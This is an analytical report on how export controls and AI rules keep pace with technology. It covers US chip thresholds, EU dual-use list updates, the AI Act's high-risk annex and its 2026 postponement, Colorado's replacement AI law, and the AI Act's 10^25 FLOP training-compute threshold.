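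The density test made simple evasion harder but did not end it. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below a separate limit of 2,400 for less dense chips. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Sending a letter to one company is much faster than writing a new formula, but it leaves other companies less certain about which chips need a licence. A drawback of the broader tests is that they also covered powerful gaming chips, as CSET points out.

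The 2023 rules kept the limit at 4,800, although chips were improving quickly. Officials would have expected to raise it under the earlier policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had rejected that policy and said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit serves that aim because it becomes stricter as the best chips pull further ahead of those China can buy without a licence. Improvements in chips make such a limit ineffective only when Chinese companies can make or smuggle chips above it, or when ordinary products such as gaming chips reach it.

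### The EU's yearly update

The EU controls dual-use exports through Regulation 2021/821. Its Annex I lists the items that need a licence, including computers above a set number of weighted teraflops. Until 2014, Parliament and the Council had to pass each update of the list as an ordinary law. They adopted a list in 2009 and did not replace it until 2012. In 2014 they gave the Commission the power to amend the list by delegated act, and it has issued a new version about once a year since the end of 2014.

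The Commission usually adopts the update in September or October, and the update enters into force between November and January. This is far more regular than the Commission's record on hazardous substances in electronics, although both systems use delegated acts to change an annex. The difference is that most decisions about dual-use items are made elsewhere, as governments negotiate the technical limits in Wassenaar and in similar groups for nuclear, chemical and missile technology. The regulation requires the Commission to amend the annex in line with the commitments that member states have accepted in those groups.

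The Commission therefore doesn't have to notice that a limit is out of date, weigh evidence from competing companies or decide how strict to be. Wassenaar normally agrees its changes at a meeting each December, which gives the Commission a fixed starting point, and the Commission puts all the year's changes into one act. Member states also have a reason to want the update on time, since they have already promised their partners to apply the new controls.

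An update of this kind takes effect about a year after Wassenaar's decision. If computer performance doubles every 18 months, the threshold is by then off by a factor of 1.6, not counting growth during the negotiations. That is tolerable if the negotiators allow for some growth. The United States also has to turn Wassenaar's decisions into its own rules, and it still reports to Congress when it raises the computer limit. After the December 2015 meeting, it was not much faster than the EU, sending that report on 1 June 2016 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*).

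The weakness of the European system is that the Commission can update its control list on time only if the Wassenaar negotiators agree on changes for it to copy. Wassenaar decides by consensus, and Russia is a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the members could no longer agree on many new controls, including those on quantum computers and some equipment for making advanced chips. Several EU countries added such items to national lists instead, starting with Spain in May 2023. An exporter in Spain could then need a licence for a machine that a competitor elsewhere in the EU could ship without one.

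In September 2025 the Commission used the yearly update to add many of these items to Annex I, although Wassenaar had not formally adopted the controls. The additions included quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. The update entered into force on 15 November 2025, two and a half years after Spain's list.

The Commission relied on the commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar. This fits the wording of the Commission's power, which doesn't expressly require a unanimous decision by the group. But it gives the Commission more choice than it had when it copied a list that every member had approved, which was close to the mechanical exercise that the Court of Justice accepted for heated tobacco. If an exporter challenged the 2025 additions, judges would have to decide whether a state can accept a commitment "as a member" of a group that never adopted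 the commitment.

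## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses and the postponement of its rules

The Commission has to work out for itself when AI has changed enough to make the AI Act's list of high-risk uses wrong, and then show that an amendment meets the Act's conditions. When it updates the EU's list of dual-use goods, by contrast, it mostly copies limits that governments have already negotiated under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Commission completed its first review of the high-risk list in May 2026, before the high-risk rules applied to anyone, and made no amendments. Weeks later, Parliament and the Council postponed those rules by 16 months.

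### Eight areas and the uses inside them

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists eight areas and, within each, the specific uses of AI that count as high-risk. The table pairs one listed use from each area with a similar use that the annex excludes or doesn't clearly cover.

| Area | Listed use | Similar use outside the list, or not clearly on it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising people's emotions | Confirming that someone is who they claim to be |
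| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the electricity supply | Other software that keeps the supply reliable |
| Education | Deciding who gets a university place | Apps for people who teach themselves |
| Employment | Filtering job applications | Assigning shifts by availability alone |
| Essential services | Pricing life and health insurance | Pricing car insurance; screening tenants |
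| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence | Cameras that detect traffic offences |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum applications | Checking travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Influencing how people vote | Planning the logistics of a political campaign |

Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and make their systems accurate and robust. The same duties will apply to AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and toys. A developer of an Annex III system is exempt if the system meets the Act's conditions for posing no significant risk, but it then has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

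Annex III lists uses of AI, regardless of how the systems work. A tool that filters job applications is covered whether it runs on a simple statistical model or a large language model. This approach has kept the annex applicable as the technology changed. Its weakness is that most entries cover systems "intended to be used" for a purpose, and the most widely used AI systems no longer have a single purpose. Suppose a small employer asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank 200 job applicants. The chatbot's developer never intended it for recruitment and may have prohibited that use. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the developer's duties, so the employer could face obligations written for software companies.

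The Commission's guidelines on classification are supposed to settle such questions, but they were still a draft in May 2026. Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the draft, having a human involved in the decision does not take a system off the list.

### What the Commission may add

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add a use to Annex III by delegated act if the use falls within one of the annex's eight areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equivalent to that of the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, whether a human can override it, whether it has already caused harm, how reversible that harm is and whether other EU laws already deal with the problem. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided this doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

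Car insurance arguably falls under essential services, and the annex already lists life and health insurance. If the Commission found that AI pricing was preventing poorer drivers from getting cover and doing damage comparable to that of uses already listed, it could use this power to add car insurance in about eight months. It could not add an AI companion app for lonely teenagers, because none of the eight areas clearly fits. However dangerous the app proved to be, regulating it as high-risk would probably require a new area, which only Parliament and the Council can create. Nicotine pouches fell outside the tobacco directive for a similar reason.

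The test of equivalent risk is also vague. Annex III includes both software that monitors exams for cheating and software that helps to decide asylum claims, and Article 7 doesn't specify which of them a new use has to match. The Commission claims some discretion in applying the test. That makes the power more flexible than the tobacco directive's sales percentages, but the Commission would find it harder to defend a delegated act in court as the simple application of a fixed rule.

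The review clause, Article 112, also separates the listed uses from the eight areas they fall under. The Commission must review the listed uses and the banned practices every year, but it has until 2 August 2028 to review the areas, and must then do so every four years. If it proposed a ninth area on that date and the legislators took 20 months to adopt it, which is their average, the new area would become law in April 2030.

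### The first yearly review

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is dated 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission asked governments and the public for their views and searched records of incidents involving AI.

At the meetings on Annex III, many of the member states present said they saw no need to change it, and seven confirmed this in writing. A majority of those present said the same about the banned practices, and nine confirmed it in writing. The member states generally considered changes to Annex III premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the classification guidelines were not yet available.

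The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Around 20% of respondents suggested additions to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, and just over 10% suggested new bans. The Commission wrote that a "substantial number" considered the list adequate. But it counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied, so the consultation is weak evidence of support for the existing list.

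The Commission took the incidents mainly from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects reports automatically, mostly from the news. The database contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as copyright disputes and breaches of the GDPR. About 10% concerned products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission set both groups aside, along with hypothetical harms and cases that the Act's transparency rules should address, and examined the remaining 30% or so (roughly 1,140 incidents) more closely. About two thirds of these related to the banned practices and one third to the areas in Annex III.

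The Commission did not publish how many of the incidents in the Annex III areas matched a listed use. It said the database's short summaries did not allow precise figures, and wrote only that a "substantial portion" probably matched and a "considerable number" did not clearly do so. Its caution is fair, but without figures nobody can use the review to measure how much the list misses or compare the result with next year's review.

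The evidence was also old, with the newest incident dating from May 2025, a year before publication. If each yearly review takes that long to publish, it will describe the previous generation of products.

The Commission marked several gaps for further monitoring:

- AI that screens tenants, or decides who can get a phone or electricity contract;
- insurance other than life and health cover;
- debt collection;
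- infrastructure software that is important for reliability but isn't a safety component; and
- political disinformation, mostly deepfake videos and images (realistic fakes made with AI).

All of these could plausibly fit into an existing area, so the Commission could add them by delegated act if it found the risk high enough. It expected the guidelines to show that some were already covered.

### Companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes

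Several respondents and one member state brought up chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support. The Commission replied that existing law covers some of them. A chatbot that claims to treat depression is probably a medical device. One that manipulates users or exploits their vulnerabilities, causing significant harm, may break the AI Act's bans. One that reads users' emotions from their faces or voices may be high-risk under the biometrics heading. The Commission accepted that most other self-help chatbots fit none of the listed uses and promised to collect evidence "in the coming years".

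These rules might not cover a companion app that keeps a lonely user talking for hours if its maker claims no medical benefit. The maker would still have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but they usually know that. Companion apps were already familiar to legislators when the EU adopted the AI Act. Sixteen months earlier, in February 2023, the Italian data protection authority had restricted Replika, a companion chatbot, because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

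The Commission reached a clearer conclusion on sexual deepfakes. It found that the Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not cover AI systems that produce nude images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, because such systems don't manipulate their victims into doing anything.

Changing the list of banned practices requires legislation, so the Commission could only report a "potential regulatory gap". Legislators had already negotiated a ban two weeks earlier in the bill that postponed the high-risk rules, although the Commission's proposal had not contained one.

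The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. DeepNude, an app that generated fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed women, appeared in June 2019, so the update lag was about seven and a half years. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 regulation refers to developments since the adoption of the AI Act, but the basic technique was public almost two years before the Commission proposed the Act. The later changes were in how easy the tools were to find and how many people used them.

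### Does the Commission have to wait for experience?

The governments' position is that Annex III should not be amended without experience of the high-risk rules, which nobody can gain until the rules apply. Postponing the rules therefore postpones the amendments too. The Commission wrote that it could properly evaluate the Act's bans only after they had applied for at least a year. If it takes the same view of the high-risk rules, which now start in December 2027, it will not be ready to amend Annex III until December 2028. A delegated act would take another eight to eleven months, so the first update would arrive in the second half of 2029, five years after the Act entered into force.

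There are sensible reasons to wait before adding to the list. Companies are preparing for the current one, and each addition would force some of them to start again. The list may also already cover some uses that seem to be missing, which will be clearer once the guidelines explain what the listed uses mean. Adding tenant screening by delegated act, for example, would be wasteful if it already counted as a form of credit scoring.

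But authorities can find out whether a use is dangerous before the rules apply, because people lose homes, jobs or money to a faulty system whether or not its developer has legal duties. Authorities need experience of applying the rules to tell whether the duties work, for instance whether human oversight prevents unfair rejections or is only a formality. Article 7's criteria accordingly include harm that a use has already caused and "significant concerns" backed by documented reports. The Commission itself wrote that the Act's updating mechanism works before the high-risk rules apply.

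The handling of deepfakes is the best evidence that lawmakers can fix the Act without enforcing it first. The Commission found the gap by comparing incident reports with the text of the law, and Parliament and the Council closed it before the rules on enforcing the existing bans had begun to apply. Deepfakes were an easy case because hardly anyone defends software made to produce fake nude images of people without their consent. Companion chatbots have many satisfied users and the evidence of harm is more disputed, so waiting for better evidence is more reasonable there. But waiting for the high-risk rules to apply won't produce that evidence, because most companion chatbots will not be subject to them.

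### Late standards and a sixteen-month delay

Harmonised standards were supposed to supply the technical detail of the high-risk rules. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that date, and a new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, when the rules for Annex III were due to apply.

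In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures, which included asking a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Even with these measures, they aimed to have the standards available only by the last quarter of 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must also check each standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

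On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on the standards. The rules for Annex III would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and other guidance existed, and those for products would apply after a year (CADE, *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*). If the Commission never confirmed this, the rules would start on fixed dates. The delay could last at most 16 months (Lewis Silkin, 2025).

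If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the standards were ready, the Annex III rules would have applied from 1 August 2027, four months before the latest possible date. The public would have been protected sooner, but companies would have had only six months' notice of the date. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty and kept only the fixed dates.

Mondaq reports that the negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but still disagreed about products covered by their own safety laws. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, they negotiated again on 6 May, and the member states' representatives confirmed the agreement on 13 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before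 the old deadline.

| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
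| Bans on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The procedure took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, about as long as the quickest delegated act under the AI Act could realistically take.

### The new bans and the new powers

One of the new bans covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans are technology-neutral. A user breaks the law only by using a system to produce such material. A developer breaks it by selling a system meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards.

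The preamble sets the state of the art as the standard for safeguards. If better filters become available, developers will have to improve theirs, even if the law is not amended. An image generator that produces nude pictures of a celebrity when a user merely misspells the name would probably fail this standard, but a model that does so only after significant technical modification would not be banned on that ground.

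The regulation also gave the Commission new powers to adopt delegated acts:

- By 2 August 2027 it must specify where developers of AI in certain regulated products can skip duties under the AI Act because another EU law protects people equally well.
- It must add requirements on AI to the EU's separate law on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.
- It can update a new list of types of AI system that describes what each notified body is competent to assess.

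The last of these three lists is the only one that the Commission is expressly allowed to amend "in light of technical progress". It already has a category for emerging technologies, including "Agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. But the list is only used to help classify the organisations that assess AI systems, and adding a technology to it does not make any use of that technology high-risk. None of the new powers lets the Commission extend Annex III beyond its eight areas.

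The postponement may have suspended the Commission's power to update Annex III. That power comes from Article 7, which is in the same section of the EU AI Act as the high-risk classification rules, and the new timetable delays the whole section except the paragraph on guidelines. An annotated online edition of the Act therefore lists Article 7 as applying from 2 December 2027. But another article still grants the power for five years from 1 August 2024, which suggests that the legislators meant the Commission to be able to use it at once. If the power is suspended until December 2027, the Commission will have only 20 months of the first five-year period in which to use it, although the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The legislators could have avoided the doubt by exempting Article 7 from the delay too.

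### Was the delay justified?

The European Union argued in the regulation's preamble that keeping the old date was not justified, because delays in publishing standards and setting up national authorities would have raised companies' costs too much. A developer that guessed in August 2026 what "robust" meant might have had to redo the work when the standard came out.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli, who had worked on the AI Act for one of Parliament's negotiators, put more weight on the enforcement authorities than on harmonised standards. She pointed out that the standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. But the law can't work without someone to enforce it, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

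This seems right, and it makes the case for delay weaker than it was for medical devices. A missing certificate can take a medical device off the market. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, while developers of all the others check their own systems. Without a standard, recruitment software would still have stayed in use after August 2026. Its developers would have faced uncertainty, but authorities could have reduced it by being lenient about honest mistakes in the first year. The delay also rewarded governments that had voted for the original timetable and then caused part of the problem by missing their own deadlines under it.

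Critics attacked the delay for opposite reasons. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), thinks the AI Act demands too much of developers and argues that new dates don't fix the faults in its design. The same standards are meant to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, so a standard that suits one may mean little to another. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. Raposo also considers the computing threshold for the largest AI models hard to apply, and writes that the Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". Raposo praises the ban on sexual deepfakes because the legislators found a specific problem and fixed it, which Raposo thinks they could have done elsewhere.

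The Good Lobby, a civil society group, argues that "a delay is not a solution" and that a package promoted as simplification may have made the rules more complicated. People who want stronger protection also object that, for 16 more months, someone rejected by recruitment software can't rely on the AI Act's requirements for data quality and human oversight. The GDPR and anti-discrimination laws still apply.

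Raposo's criticism is partly unfair, because the regulation did make some substantive changes. For example, it narrowed the definition of a safety component and simplified some of the paperwork for smaller companies. But neither the legislators nor the Commission has so far used the delay to correct and update Annex III before anyone has to comply with it.

The standard on quality management was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, four days after the date of the regulation that postponed the rules. If the other standards follow by early 2027, developers will have most of a year to use them. Otherwise, legislators will be under pressure to postpone the fixed dates again, as they did four times with the rules for medical devices.

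### Systems already on the market

The delay has a lasting effect because the grandfathering clause in Article 111 exempts existing high-risk systems until their design changes significantly. The cut-off date for Annex III systems is now 2 December 2027, so every system launched during the extra 16 months can qualify for the exemption.

The exemption covers a whole type and model of system. If a company lawfully supplied one copy before the date, it can keep selling the same version to new customers afterwards. For example, a company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sells it to one employer can sell the same tool to 500 more employers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet them before the first sale.

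Protection for older models of medical devices ends in 2028 at the latest. The AI Act sets a final date only for systems intended for public authorities, so a private employer could in theory use an exempt tool indefinitely.

The Act's bans apply to old systems too. Many exemptions from its other rules may not last long, because companies change software often and a tool from 2027 will soon look dated. A significant change ends the exemption, but it is hard to decide which changes are significant. Many AI products rely on another company's language model. If that company replaces the model, a recruitment tool may rank applicants differently even though its maker hasn't changed it. Article 111 doesn't specify whether this ends the exemption. If it does, companies have a reason to stay on an old model, much as makers of older medical apps do. If it doesn't, a tool could change almost completely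 and remain exempt.

### Colorado replaces its law before it applies

The US state of Colorado also adopted a general AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024, and its legislators also postponed it, from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler). On 14 May 2026, before the original law had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Morrison Foerster (2026) called a "last-minute overhaul". The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

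The 2024 law resembled the EU's approach. It required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, and required yearly impact assessments. The new law drops both requirements but keeps duties to inform people and maintain records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

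Colorado's legislators also changed what the law covers. The new text regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences important decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Like Annex III, it applies based on what a tool does, so companies can't avoid it by changing the technique. It would not cover a companion chatbot that makes no decisions about anyone.

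New technology was not the main reason for the change in Colorado either. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that legislators had been trying to revise the law since the governor signed it in 2024. Companies criticised its demands, and in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that opposed differing state AI laws and cited Colorado's as an example (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the EU's delay as a sign of the same worries about overregulation. The EU deal came only about a week before the governor signed the new Colorado bill, so the deal can hardly have shaped it.

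Long transition periods expose a law to this kind of pressure. Companies can document the cost of preparing before anyone can identify a person the law has protected. The EU postponed its high-risk duties but kept them, while Colorado dropped its most demanding ones. Colorado's new law will apply eleven months before the EU's rules for Annex III, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

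## Training-compute thresholds in AI rules

The EU's list of high-risk uses and Colorado's law both regulate AI by how people use it. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the AI Act regulates such models "according to their capabilities" (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Capability is much harder to measure than a product's weight or speed, so legislators used the number of calculations performed in training as a proxy. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer.

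The negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023, and it was still in force in late November 2026. By then developers had trained far larger models and had learned to get much better performance from small ones.

### ChatGPT arrives during the negotiations

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council adopted its negotiating position, which mentioned general-purpose AI but left the Commission to set the duties in an implementing act. In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for all developers of what it called foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough.

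The December 2023 deal created two tiers of obligations. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The second tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make biological weapons. Developers of these models must also test them, including by trying to make them produce harmful outputs, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

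*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) calls the compute thresholds a significant shift away from technological neutrality. Unlike the list of high-risk uses, the thresholds assume a particular way of building AI, in which more training means more capability. The paper was written for a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft.

The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. That is quick for EU technology law, largely because of lucky timing. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the EU would have had to amend a law it had already passed.

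### What Article 51 does

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, individual calculations on numbers with a decimal point).

Under Article 52, a company planning a model that will take 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The company can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the company must follow the stricter rules.

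Now suppose another company needs only 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The presumption doesn't apply, but the Commission can still designate the model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, test results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

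Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. This is stricter than the reserve power over connected devices, which did not specify when to act, but weaker than a duty with a deadline. Anyone who sued the Commission for inaction would first have to show that an amendment was necessary, and the Commission would have considerable discretion to disagree.

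The paragraph gives two examples of developments that could justify a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better hardware is a reason to raise the threshold because it makes training a model with 10^25 FLOP cheaper, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it because they let a developer build a powerful model with less computing.

### How to count the calculations

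One method of estimating training compute starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The total is therefore roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

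Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the training time. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, reaches 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks.

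In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss both methods and warn that complex model designs make training compute harder to estimate. They also consider how authorities could check a developer's figure, for instance by comparing the two methods' results or monitoring large computing clusters. They propose that companies give notice when they commit resources to a training run, before training starts. A company has only a forecast at that point, so the researchers ask for clearer guidance on how certain it must be that the model will exceed the threshold.

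Outsiders are much less certain about how much compute a model's training used. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, says the estimates labeled "confident" in its database are accurate within a factor of three and those labeled "speculative" within a factor of thirty.

### The threshold drifts in both directions

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The EU's threshold was about half the training compute of the leading model of the time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

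Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also cites estimates that algorithmic progress lets developers get 1.8 to 5.3 times as much from the same compute each year. The table starts from GPT-4 and assumes fivefold growth in the largest training runs and a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The last column shows how much compute a developer would have needed in March 2023 to match a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP on the later date.

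| Date | Largest training run, on trend | Threshold as a share of it | What 10^25 FLOP is worth in 2023 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 48% | 1 × 10^25 |
| March 2024 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10% | 3 × 10^25 |
| March 2025 | 5.3 × 10^26 | 2% | 9 × 10^25 |
| March 2026 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 0.4% | 2.7 × 10^26 |

The third column shows over-inclusion. GPT-4 was the leading model in 2023, but on this trend a model of its size would be less than 1% of the size of the largest model by March 2026. Reaching the threshold also gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, so the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP model falls by about a third a year. The largest known data centre has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If all of that capacity could be used to train one model at 40% of top speed, the model would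 pass the EU's threshold in under five hours.

The last column shows how the threshold became under-inclusive. By March 2024 a developer could match GPT-4 with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the threshold. At the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, this would not have been possible until about June 2024, still before the AI Act entered into force.

### Powerful models below the line

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's figure. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 still beat Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks. A month later the company used V3 to build R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming.

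Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before answering. Developers create them in post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from its main body of text in pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) explains that developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques, public since September 2024, let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance.

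A model might need 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 6 × 10^23 of post-training. With the new techniques, a developer could reach the same performance with 6 × 10^24 of pre-training and the same post-training. Total compute would fall from about six times the threshold to 6.6 × 10^24, about two thirds of it. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold figure is rough and varies from test to test.

This helps explain why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Reasoning models also improve when they use more compute on each answer, and Article 51 doesn't count that compute because it is used after training.

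Distillation is another way to make a small model powerful. The developer trains it on a larger model's answers, which passes on some of the larger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The European Commission tried to deal with this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the original model's compute also counts when a company assesses whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. This closes a loophole for companies that distil their own models, but a company that distils a competitor's model may not know how much compute the competitor used.

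Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule exempts thousands of firms that make small adjustments. But post-training can greatly improve a model with a few percent of its original compute, so the rule may also exempt someone who turns an ordinary open model into a dangerous one.

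### Did the forecasts come true?

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. GPT-4 was the first, and during 2024 Epoch AI counted about two new ones a month in *Data on AI Models*. The 33 included models from Mistral in France, Aramco in Saudi Arabia and several Chinese companies.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, with the number added each year still rising. If two models were added each month from June 2025, the total would reach about 117, near the bottom of that range. The rate would have to rise substantially for the total to reach 306.

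Forecasts for larger models are harder to confirm. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 for the later date. Its mid-2025 list contained only two models estimated to be that large, xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the trend in the table.

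After that, the largest publicly known training runs fell behind the trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, the largest run by then would have been almost twelve times as large. Part of the gap probably comes from the shift to post-training and part from secrecy, since the leading companies now publish few details about training. There seems to be no public count for the end of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can properly check the forecasts.

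The Commission is better placed to check whether the threshold is still appropriate, because developers must notify it. The companies' secrecy makes this hard for anyone else.

### Fourteen months without a new number

The Commission has changed another compute figure quickly. Its guidelines use training compute to help identify which models count as general-purpose. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a working paper from earlier in 2025 had suggested 10^22 FLOP. The final text raised this to 10^23, combined with the ability to produce language, or images or video from text. Officials could change the figure within months because it appears only in guidelines, whereas changing the 10^25 figure in the Act itself requires a delegated act.

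In July 2025 the Commission seemed ready to start on a delegated act to update the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that the Commission would brief member states on its plan on 18 September. It preferred to keep the change separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law, which was sensible because it could amend the threshold without reopening the AI Act. A delegated act under the AI Act takes roughly eight to eleven months, so if the Commission had begun drafting after that meeting, a new threshold could have arrived between May and August 2026, in time for the start of enforcement or just after it.

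The Joint Research Centre also provided technical groundwork. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it worked with outside experts on six studies of how to classify models, and it released the studies in October 2025. In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommended regular reviews of the threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

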